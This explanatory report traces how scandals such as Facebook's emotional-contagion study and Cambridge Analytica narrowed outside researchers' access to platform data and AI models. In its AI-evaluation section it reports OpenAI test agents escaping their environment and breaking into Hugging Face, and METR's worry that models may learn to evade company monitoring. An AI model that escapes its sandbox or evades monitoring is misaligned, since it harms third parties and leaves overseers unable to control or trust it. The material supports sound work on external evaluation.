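# How research-ethics scandals have narrowed outside researchers' access to platforms and AI models

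## How do outside researchers get access to platforms and AI models?

Outside researchers study a company's social platform or AI model without working for the company. Most are academics, journalists or staff of nonprofits. Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues used more than 4.5 million Twitter posts in their 2018 study of how true and false news spread. Academics could then collect that many posts for free, according to *The Data Transparency Crisis* by NetLab UFRJ, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. Outside evaluators such as METR (an American nonprofit) and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, for dangerous abilities such as skill at cyberattacks.

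Social media posts and AI models are stored on companies' servers, so most outside research on them depends on the companies' permission. Since the mid-2010s, companies have withdrawn that permission more than once after a scandal over how someone did research. How easily they can withdraw it depends on how the researcher got access.

### Platform data

The most convenient route is an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data from a company's servers. Companies design APIs mainly for businesses, which might use YouTube's to upload videos automatically. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown et al., 2025) describes research as an incidental benefit of APIs, with Twitter's former Academic API as the notable exception. The company that runs an API can close it, charge for it or change what it returns, any of which can ruin a study in progress. Researchers at New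 York University's Center for Social Media and Politics have experienced this themselves. Their submission to the British communications regulator, *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access*, reports that platforms often share only part of the data or revoke tools "with minimal notice".

Researchers can start scraping, or automatically collecting data from web pages, without anyone's consent. A company can't fully prevent this while its pages are public, but it can make scraping slow and risky. Platforms limit how fast visitors can load pages and monitor for behaviour that looks automated. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) reports that their terms of service, the contract users accept when they open an account, uniformly forbid scraping and fake accounts. Researchers who break these terms risk a closed account or a lawsuit. US courts have somewhat reduced the legal risk. In *Meta v.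 Bright Data*, one of the cases the paper cites, the court reasoned that visitors who don't log in haven't agreed to the terms. This helps only with pages that are visible without an account, and much of Facebook and Instagram requires a login.

Companies can also put softer pressure on researchers. A researcher who uses both scraping and an API may hesitate to publish scraped data for fear of losing the API, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker (2026), in *6 principles for independent research in a digital world*, criticise journals that accept certain company data only when the company has authorised its use, a policy that gives a company's threats more force than the law alone would.

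Volunteers can also supply data. In data donation, a person downloads a copy of their own records from a platform and gives it to a researcher, or installs a browser extension that records what they see. Volunteers decide what to share, and their data can include private material from several platforms and over long periods, which public APIs rarely offer, according to *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026). But a sound sample takes a lot of money and time, and participants tend to be good with technology, which skews the sample. Volunteers can withdraw, and the company can interfere because it designs the export file and can object to the extension. *PETLP* (2025), a guide to collecting social media data lawfully, mentions a project that had its users' informed consent to collect advertising data but still met resistance from the platform.

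Researchers can scrape public data, and individuals can donate the data they can obtain about themselves. Platforms also hold much that neither method reaches, and in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms*, Boutopoulou (2026) argues for an independent intermediary that could open it to researchers. For now, researchers usually need a partnership, in which the company supplies data or helps run a study under an agreement. Meta, Facebook's parent company, did this for research on the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, a scholar who analysed that collaboration, called the result "independence by permission". A company can close this route by not agreeing to another project, and Mimizuka and colleagues found no comparable arrangement after the election studies. The company also controls the evidence. When Meta gave data on web links to Social Science One, an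 academic data-sharing initiative, researchers had no other data to check it against.

Laws can take part of the decision about access away from companies. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, and lets vetted researchers request non-public data. Mimizuka and colleagues point out that platforms may still screen applicants for the public data. Britain has passed a law that allows for such a scheme but has not yet set one up. The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce (2026), established under the national research funder, told Parliament that access in Britain depends on "fragmented and largely platform-controlled mechanisms".

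### AI models

Most people can open an ordinary account with a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and query its models through a chat window or an API, which is enough for a good deal of research. But account holders must follow the company's usage policies, and the company can suspend their accounts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public version of a model also has safeguards that may hide what the model can do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few answers for sound statistics.

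Some companies subsidise researchers. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for twelve months, for the same models its customers can buy. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company checks whether each proposal fits its own research priorities. The usage policies still apply, and a researcher who thinks a safety study led to a ban can appeal through the help centre. Researchers in the programme therefore face the same risk of suspension as any customer. Proposals for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research, are meant to reduce that risk.

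A few outside evaluators test models before release, with access the public does not have. For METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning text and answers to a questionnaire about its key claims. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI required review and approval of the post. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information.

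Outside evaluators get little time to test a model. They had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues report, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer also generally decides whether a test happens at all. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

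Outside researchers get the closest access by working inside a company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving a METR team "employee-like access". People in this position are usually called embedded evaluators. The case for embedding them is that danger can arise long before a model reaches the public. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

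METR described a related problem in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. If a future model misbehaves less, it may have improved or it may have learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR thinks traditional pre-release testing cannot rule out the second possibility, because the evidence is in the company's internal systems. Working at the company's offices does not guarantee an answer either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices had six days and could not query the main model involved.

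### Black-box and deeper access

Researchers with black-box access can only send a model inputs and see its outputs. Deeper access is anything beyond that, such as the model's internal activity, versions without safeguards, training records, or time with staff. Writers draw the boundary in different places. Charnock and colleagues count access to a version without safeguards and to the model's written reasoning as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts the reasoning one level up, under "gray-box" access.

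According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator who has only a model's inputs and outputs needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to examine it further. The exception is a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough computing power can then study its internal workings, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

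Goyal and colleagues studied how to tell whether a model's reported output came from the input an auditor chose, which the output alone cannot show. For example, an auditor checking whether a lender's model treats two groups fairly might ask the lender to run it on a particular applicant. A dishonest lender could run the model on a different applicant and report that result instead. The result might not look false, because the model did produce it.

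To simulate this kind of swap, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. They then trained a second network to tell honest reports from manipulated ones and varied how much information it received about each classifier. At the lowest level of access, it received the classifier's prediction. Higher levels added the raw score behind the prediction and then the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the computation), starting near the output and working back toward the input. The network's success depended heavily on its level of access. The early hidden layers helped most, probably because they keep the clearest trace of what the classifier actually received.

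These classifiers were tiny compared with a frontier model, and many questions do not require such deep access. When Goyal and colleagues had their auditor estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, extra queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals.

### Permission and ethics approval

A company writes terms of service that set out what users may do with its service, and it can enforce them by closing accounts. An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board or IRB, is a committee, usually at a university, that reviews research on people before it starts. Its members ask what risks the participants would run, whether they have agreed to take part, and how the researchers will protect their data. The board can stop a study at its own university, but it cannot make a company give researchers access to its servers.

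Ethics approval is separate from the data holder's permission. An institutional review board (IRB) may approve a scraping study that a platform's terms forbid, and a company may allow an experiment on its users that no board has reviewed. Some projects need both. Lancieri and colleagues describe how a researcher who wants US Census Bureau records that could identify people must sometimes pass a background check, take training, get approval from both an IRB and the Bureau, and sign a data-handling agreement. The IRB judges whether the study treats people properly, while the Bureau judges whether to trust the researcher with its records. The Bureau vets little of the research content beyond its statistical merit and any threat to the Bureau's mission and reputation. A platform that shares data voluntarily, by contrast, can reject a project because it dislikes the question.

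Some AI research that could harm people may also never come before an ethics board. A test of whether a model can break into a computer, for example, formally has no human participants, but people could be harmed if it went wrong.

### Three kinds of wrong and a disputed consequence

Research scandals differ in whom they hurt. Experimenting on people without telling them wrongs the participants, who had no chance to refuse, even if no data leaks and nobody is measurably harmed. The best-known case is Facebook's emotional-contagion study, which altered what users saw in their news feeds. Failing to protect personal data wrongs the people whose records reach someone they never chose to share them with. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, for example, involved personal data that was obtained through Facebook's API and used for commercial and political purposes. A test can also harm people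 or organisations that have no part in the research, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face.

The companies themselves were at fault in some of these scandals. Facebook's own staff took part in the emotional-contagion study, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. Different scandals also call for different remedies. Closing an API can keep personal data from leaking through it, but it would not stop a covert experiment run from an ordinary user account.

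Many researchers believe that research-ethics scandals lead companies to shut out people who had no part in them. Their main example is Cambridge Analytica. According to Mimizuka and colleagues, Facebook responded to it by restricting its main API so severely that researchers lost every method of systematic data collection that its terms allowed. A company under public attack can shut off shared access much faster than it can vet everyone who uses it.

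A competing explanation is that companies would have closed access anyway, and that a scandal at most gave them a respectable reason. Mimizuka and colleagues and NetLab UFRJ both also cite a financial motive, since posts became valuable as AI training data and platforms grew reluctant to give them away. Twitter ended free API access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and collecting a dataset on the scale of the Vosoughi study then required a plan that cost $42,500 a month. Lancieri and colleagues add that platforms have little interest in releasing data that could reveal harmful practices, and that companies have abused privacy claims to avoid scrutiny. AI developers also have commercial reasons to resist deeper access, chiefly to protect trade secrets.

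If scandals lead companies to restrict researchers' access, the restrictions should come soon after a scandal, mainly at the company involved and on the type of access that was misused. If companies are instead motivated by money or fear of scrutiny, access should also shrink at those with no scandal, once they can sell their data or research findings begin to embarrass them. A company's stated reason is weak evidence either way, because one that already wanted to close its API would also cite privacy.

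## What did the Facebook emotional-contagion study do, and what did the backlash change?

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users who did not know they were in it. Facebook changed what they saw to find out whether emotions spread between people online, as they do in person. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper in June 2014. Adam Kramer, the lead author, worked on Facebook's data science team, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University at the time of the study.

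According to *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014), a post by Facebook's chief technology officer, the company ran the study to find out whether friends' cheerful posts made people feel bad, as studies in 2011 had suggested.

### The experiment

Facebook users see their friends' posts mainly in the News Feed, where an algorithm chooses what to show because friends write more than anyone has time to read. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook withheld some posts with positive words from one group of users and some posts with negative words from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, a post with the targeted kind of word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. Omitted posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear in the feed on another visit. The experiment did not affect private messages.

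The researchers sorted posts with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that looks for words on fixed lists. A post counted as positive if it had at least one positive word and as negative if it had at least one negative word. Because 46.8% of posts were positive and only 22.4% were negative, withholding a given share of positive posts removed more of the feed than withholding the same share of negative posts. To separate the effect of emotional content from the effect of seeing fewer posts, the researchers gave each group its own control group, which lost a similar share of all posts at random. For a user who lost 10% of positive posts, the proper comparison was a user who lost 4.68% of all posts.

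The researchers then ran the same program on what the users themselves wrote that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once, and together they wrote more than 122 million words. The table shows how each group differed from its controls, with the paper's percentages converted to words per thousand.

| Posts withheld | Positive words per 1,000 | Negative words per 1,000 | Total words written |
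|---|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | 1 fewer | 0.4 more | 3.3% fewer |
| Some negative posts | 0.6 more | 0.7 fewer | 0.3% fewer |

These effects on emotional words were tiny. Participants wrote about 200 words each during the week, and those shown fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The largest effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02, meaning the groups differed by a fiftieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The smallest had a d of 0.001. Kramer and his co-authors anticipated this objection, arguing that small effects add up on a site of Facebook's size. By their estimate, even the smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

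It is also unclear how far the word counts measured emotion. A post that says "I am not happy" contains a positive word. The psychologist John Grohol thought the researchers "put too much faith in the tools", according to The Atlantic's *Everything we know about Facebook's secret mood manipulation experiment*. People may also copy the tone of what they read without feeling any different. The researchers argued that copying alone would not explain why users who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. But this effect was tiny too, with a d of 0.008. The averages also can't show whether a few vulnerable users reacted much more strongly than the rest.

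### How the study avoided ethics review

American universities review research on people under federal regulations called the Common Rule, which usually require informed consent and a chance to opt out. The regulations were about 40 years old in 2014 and predated social media, as Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* noted. Facebook, a private company, did not have to follow them.

Cornell's ethics board decided that it did not need to review the part Cornell researchers played in the study. In a statement published in VentureBeat's *Cornell University we didn't review Facebook's mood manipulation experiment*, the university said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never the data. The board concluded that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research". Facebook had already finished the experiment before anyone consulted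 the board, so a review could no longer have protected the participants.

A Cornell spokesman told The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that Hancock and Guillory had only taken part in initial discussions with Facebook and analysed the results. That does not fit easily with the published paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research. Even so, the board may have read the rules correctly. Under federal guidance, being "engaged" in research depends mainly on dealing with participants or their identifiable data, so a professor can help design an experiment without falling under the rule. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, agreed that the federal policy did not require Cornell to review the study.

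PNAS requires its authors to follow the Common Rule. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook did not have to comply with the rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. The editors had therefore considered publication appropriate. Verma still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

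### The consent objection and the reply

Critics' main complaints were that participants had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no independent body had given the study a meaningful ethical review, according to "Emotional Contagion" in the textbook *Bit by Bit*. The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. In research ethics, informed consent normally means that people know about a particular study and can refuse to join it, but none of the 689,003 participants could refuse.

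*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that the strength of the reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook. One of the researchers received hundreds of concerned emails from the public. Kramer and Facebook both apologised.

Some ethicists thought the critics had gone too far. In July 2014, Meyer and four co-authors, writing on behalf of 27 other ethicists, published the comment "Misjudgements will drive social trials underground" in *Nature*. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014), one of the co-authors, the philosopher Alex John London, thought that Facebook should have sought an ethics board's review and that asking for consent would have been better. But he did not think explicit consent was necessary, because users could reasonably expect the company to alter its ranking algorithm.

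Internet companies also routinely run experiments like Facebook's, called A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. *All the world's a laboratory*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes an earlier Facebook experiment that randomly blocked some updates from the feeds of a pool of about 250 million users. The psychologist Yarkoni argued in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* that it was "deeply counterproductive" to attack one of the few companies that sometimes published its results. Nearly all the others hid theirs, and Yarkoni expected the controversy to make Facebook more like them.

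Meyer (2015) later developed the defence into a general argument about what she called the "A/B illusion". A company that changes its product for everyone on a hunch also acts without its users' consent, and it learns nothing about whether the change hurts them. People rarely object to this, but they object when the company tries the change on half its users and compares the results. Meyer argued that the experiment is sometimes the more ethical choice. By this argument, Facebook's News Feed was already affecting people's moods, and only a test could show how.

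The argument works only if each version would be acceptable on its own. Someone who thinks Facebook should never hide good news from users to see whether their mood drops will object to the experiment, and comparing it with an untested policy won't change their mind. Yarkoni's separate worry about secrecy is a reason to avoid punishing companies for publishing, but a company could publish its experiments and also ask participants for consent.

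### Do people object to experiments themselves?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to test whether the A/B illusion is real, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, others that the director hung posters of them in every treatment room, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average and the posters 4.35, but the experiment 2.74.

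The same pattern appeared in most of the other scenarios, though it was usually weaker. In one about enrolling employees in retirement plans, 19% objected to each policy and 37% objected to an experiment comparing them. The researchers coded participants' reasons in four of the studies. Among participants who had read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had read about a single policy, even though the people in the single-policy scenarios had no more say.

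*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a restaurant serves a dessert with either dairy or peanuts, and that 30% of customers can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. Each dessert would draw objections from 30% of customers, but 60% would object to an experiment that assigned desserts at random, even if none of them disliked experiments. The experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes least. The original participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the rating of the less-liked policy by pairing people who had rated different policies. Across the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion had disappeared.

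Heck, Chabris and colleagues then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, 2020). In four of five scenarios, the experiment still scored below the policy each person liked least. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy. But 37% ranked the experiment best of the three options, so the aversion is far from universal.

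In 2023, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis reproduced the original effect but did not find it consistently in six modified versions, and concluded that experiment aversion does not generalise (Aarhus University, *Researchers dismantle research bomb*). Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the modified versions changed too many things at once to tell which change mattered, and that some of the measures had shown the effect.

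A sizeable minority of people seem to dislike some experiments more than the policies being tested. This supports Facebook less than it appears to, because the scenarios compared policies that most people found acceptable. Dietvorst and colleagues argued that the famous controversies, including Facebook's, arose because the treatments themselves were objectionable.

Publicity may have shaped the reaction too. In *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014) described research scenarios to 3,539 people, including one based on Facebook's experiment. Those who had already heard of the real study responded so differently that the researchers focused on the 2,102 who had not.

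### What Facebook changed

Facebook announced new research rules in October 2014. Schroepfer conceded that the company should have considered ways to study the question without an experiment, and that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the plan. The new guidelines required an enhanced review before studies of particular groups (such as people of a certain age) or deeply personal matters (such as emotions) could start. A panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff would conduct these reviews. Facebook would also train new engineers in research practices and collect its published academic research on a website.

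The rules covered internal studies as well as those meant for publication, which partly addressed the worry that only companies that publish would face scrutiny. They also required further review of any project with an academic partner, the only announced change aimed at outside researchers. Schroepfer did not announce any new way for users to consent or refuse.

Critics had wanted independent review, but Facebook's panel was made up of its own staff. On the day of the announcement, a commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) asked whether the panel's legal, privacy and policy staff had any training in research ethics, and whether Facebook's scientists could appeal if the panel arbitrarily rejected a proposal. The commentary also warned against repeating the problems of university review boards, which sometimes approve bad studies and block good ones, at companies.

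*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) gives a fuller account of the review process, which the company also described in a law review article. Every proposal went first to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine product tests, such as changing the colour of a button, and sent sensitive proposals to a group of five people with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. This group sometimes consulted outside experts. A study sent to the group could start only when all five members agreed that its benefits to Facebook, its users and society were clear and that the possible harms had been dealt with.

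An experiment on users' emotions would probably have gone to the full group under this system. But the group could have approved it without users' consent, since Jackman did not list consent as a condition. Jackman also did not say how many proposals the group had rejected or changed, so outsiders could not tell how strict it was.

### Did Facebook publish or share less afterwards?

There is little evidence that the backlash made Facebook more secretive. Yarkoni's remark was a prediction, and Schroepfer promised that the company would keep publishing in peer-reviewed journals and working with academics. Three years later, *IRB Collaborations With Tech Companies Could Mean What to the IRB?* (2017) reported that Elizabeth Buchanan, a research ethicist at the University of Wisconsin-Stout, saw "ongoing and growing connections" between academics and industry, though Buchanan was speaking of technology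 companies in general.

The best available numbers are indirect. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, PNAS and related journals. About half had at least one author who had recently been funded by, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and the share rose from 2020 onward. Meta was the most common partner. These figures show no sign of a lasting retreat from academic work, but they count researchers' ties to companies, which are a poor guide to how much data Facebook shared or how many experiments it kept to itself. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, so a company can appear in many papers while most researchers get nothing from it.

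Facebook still ran experiments with academics after the backlash. Its studies with outside scholars around the 2020 US election included experiments on how feed ranking affected users' political attitudes. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) treats these studies as the most notable case of a platform opening its experiments to academics, which companies do far more rarely than they run experiments for themselves.

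A count of publications would also miss unfavorable findings, which are the main thing a cautious company might hide. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* notes that Meta has published studies linking Facebook to longer life, greater well-being and higher voter turnout, while leaked documents revealed internal research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health. Its authors knew of no published Facebook study of an intervention against hate speech that had failed or made things worse. Such selective publishing could have increased after 2014 without reducing the number of papers, but nobody outside the company has the records to check.

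The evidence is clearer that a later scandal made some people at Meta wary of research. In 2021, after The Wall Street Journal reported on the internal Instagram studies, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg suggested in an email that the company do less research into harms, and remarked that Apple did not seem to study such things, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst testified in a Tennessee trial that the company should not release its user research, because a famous leak had shown that people would misrepresent it. Both cases fit Yarkoni's reasoning that bad publicity teaches companies to keep quiet. But both men were reacting to leaked findings about Meta's products, so neither case shows that the 2014 outcry had this effect.

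### AOL and Netflix

Two earlier scandals had a more direct effect on researchers, because they involved data that companies had released. In August 2006 the internet company AOL posted about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced usernames with numbers, but people often search for their own names, towns and illnesses. Within days, New York Times reporters had used the searches to identify Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia. AOL took the file down, but copies had already spread online. The company apologised, and its chief technology officer resigned.

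Later that year, the film rental company Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 anonymised subscribers. It offered $1 million to anyone who could make its predictions of what people would like 10% more accurate. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could usually find that person's whole record. Netflix paid the prize in 2009 and planned a second contest with new data. It cancelled the second contest in March 2010, after subscribers sued and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, raised questions.

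AOL and Netflix each responded by ending the kind of release that had exposed people. Facebook had no such release to end in 2014, since its experiment had not revealed anyone's posts to outsiders. It announced in April 2014 that it would tighten its API so that apps lost access to data about users' friends, but this was before the paper appeared and so was not a response to the outcry. Much tighter limits followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018.

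## What data access did researchers lose after Cambridge Analytica?

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users in 2014 and 2015 from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. On April 30, 2015, almost three years before the scandal broke in March 2018, Facebook ended the type of access Kogan had used. After the scandal, Facebook restricted access to much other data, including posts and comments on public pages, which many researchers studied and Kogan's project had not needed.

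### How the data left Facebook

The first version of the Graph API, Facebook's API for outside apps, let people who logged in to an app give it data about their friends as well as themselves. The friends did not have to use the app or know about it, and only their privacy settings could keep their data out.

Kogan already had such an app, which his university lab used for research on emotions and friendship. In early 2014 SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent company, took an interest in work by other Cambridge psychologists, who had shown that the pages people "like" on Facebook can predict their personality. SCL wanted such predictions for American voters. Kogan (2018) told a British parliamentary committee, in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, that SCL first asked the psychologist David Stillwell for a dataset called myPersonality. Stillwell declined because he had told participants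 the data was for academic use.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later brought a case against Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2019), the project then went as follows:

1. On May 29, 2014, Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR). On June 4 GSR agreed to collect Facebook data on people in 11 US states, score their personalities and match them to voter records that SCL would supply.
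2. Over the summer, the survey firm Qualtrics recruited Americans, who earned a few dollars for answering questions and letting the app read their profiles. Half of them refused at first to share their profiles. The project then added a promise not to download "your name or any other identifiable information".
3. The app took each participant's Facebook ID anyway, which leads to a named profile. It also took their gender, birth date, city, list of friends and page likes. From the friends it took the same details, apart from their own lists of friends, and their names.
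4. Kogan used the participants' answers and likes to train a model that predicted personality from likes alone. He then ran it on the friends, who had answered no questions.
5. GSR sent SCL the scores and matched voter records. In 2015 it added the other 39 states, and its last delivery was in May of that year.

Kogan told the committee that SCL's data came from the paid surveys and none of it from "thisisyourdigitallife", the personality quiz that press reports usually describe. He said the quiz came later and attracted only a few hundred people. He also called the scores "highly inaccurate" and estimated that they were right about all five personality traits for 1% of people and wrong about all five for 6%. Kogan had reason to play down the product, but its accuracy did not affect whether the people in the dataset had agreed to be included.

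### From 270,000 installations to 87 million people

About 270,000 people installed the app. Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2018), in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, estimated that the information of up to 87 million people might have reached Cambridge Analytica:

87,000,000 ÷ 270,000 ≈ 322

Each installation therefore exposed about 322 people on average, including the participant. The average participant must have had more than 321 friends, because some participants had friends in common and Facebook counted each account once. Only about 0.3% of the 87 million people had installed the app.

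The FTC gave lower figures of 250,000 to 270,000 participants and 50 to 65 million friends, or 185 to 260 friends for each participant. At least 30 million of these people were identifiable Americans. By either the FTC's count or Facebook's, one participant's agreement released data about hundreds of other people. Facebook deliberately gave a maximum because it did not know exactly what the app had passed on.

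### Kogan's two roles and the ethics reviews

Kogan was a lecturer at the University of Cambridge and co-owned GSR. The university allowed its academics to have outside businesses if they ran them in a personal capacity and had no conflict of interest. The University of Cambridge (2018) reported Kogan's assurances that GSR used no university facilities and none of his academic data. Kogan said in evidence that GSR had removed the references to Cambridge and academic use from the app's terms. The new terms allowed GSR to sell participants' data.

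Facebook said Kogan "lied to us" and broke its rules by passing the data to SCL, but it accepted that he had first obtained the data through the proper channels. Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, reported that Kogan later sued the company for defamation over its claims that he had lied.

Kogan told the committee that the university's ethics committees had approved all his academic work, but he did not claim that they had approved GSR's commercial project. In 2015 he applied to use GSR's data in his academic research, and the university refused. A member of the University Ethics Committee wrote in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Don’t blame Cambridge for Facebook’s privacy crisis* that Kogan appealed and the University Ethics Committee upheld the refusal because the app's users had consented but their friends, who accounted for most of the data, had not.

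The same objection applied to research that, by Kogan's account, the university had approved. His academic app had 5,000 to 15,000 participants and also collected their friends' likes and demographic details. At 185 to 322 people per participant, it could have reached roughly 1 to 5 million people. In a few studies, Kogan's lab also collected private messages from 1,000 to 2,000 participants. In Varsity's *Cambridge researcher revealed he had access to ‘very sensitive, private’ Facebook messages*, he said that all these users had explicitly consented, but he did not mention asking the people they had exchanged messages with.

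University review was therefore stricter on one occasion than on others, but it did not cover the transfer that caused the scandal, because GSR was a private company and its work for SCL was not university research. The university could still have looked into Kogan's outside business. Bill Cooke, a management professor at the University of York, asked it to in 2015, after the first press reports, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal ‘inadequate’*.

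### The first closure, 2014 to 2015

Facebook announced the end of friend-data access on April 30, 2014, before GSR existed. Spehar (2014) explained in *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0* that people were often surprised when a friend shared their information with an app. In the new version, each person would decide what to share about themselves. Facebook would also review any app that asked for more than a person's public profile, email address and list of friends.

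New apps had to follow these rules immediately, but existing apps had until April 30, 2015. GSR kept the old access for the extra year because it had taken over an existing app from Kogan's lab. According to the FTC, this access made Kogan an appealing partner. GSR ran all its survey waves within that year.

In *What to Expect on April 30*, published two days before the deadline, Cross (2015) told developers that Facebook would begin moving all remaining apps to the new version of its API and would remove permissions such as access to friends' photos. Researchers who mapped friendships through a volunteer's account also lost this method. Most data on public pages remained available through the API.

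After news reports in December 2015 revealed that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data, Facebook demanded that Kogan and the companies delete it. Kogan and SCL certified that they had done so, but the FTC found in 2019 that others still had the data or models built from it.

### The second closure, from April 2018

The affair became a worldwide scandal on March 17, 2018, when *The Guardian* published an investigation by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr. Facebook announced its broad restrictions on April 4, and many took effect the same day:

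- **Pages.** Until then, any app could read posts and comments on any public page. New apps now needed Facebook's approval, and existing ones had to apply for it or lose access.
- **Groups.** Apps needed approval from Facebook and from a group's administrator. They lost the list of members, and they could see who had written a post only if that member agreed.
- **Events.** Apps lost guest lists and the posts on an event's wall.
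- **Instagram.** Facebook, which owns Instagram, had planned to begin closing its older API on July 31. It brought the date forward to April 4.

Facebook also stopped apps from asking participants for their political and religious views, education, work history and reading or viewing habits, even if participants were willing to share them. Archibong (2018) added in a notice to developers, *API and Other Platform Product Changes*, that programs could no longer search Facebook for pages, groups, events or users. A researcher might use such a search to find all the pages about a vaccine before collecting their posts.

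On April 25, 2019, Facebook announced in *API Updates and Important Changes* (O'Neil, 2019) that it would remove further APIs by July 30 and might no longer permit apps "with minimal utility, such as personality quizzes". In June it curbed Graph Search, a website feature that journalists and human-rights investigators used to find public posts and photos. Casey Fiesler, a social computing researcher, told AFP that Facebook should judge particular uses of data instead of shutting off access entirely (*Amid privacy firestorm, Facebook curbs research tool*, 2019).

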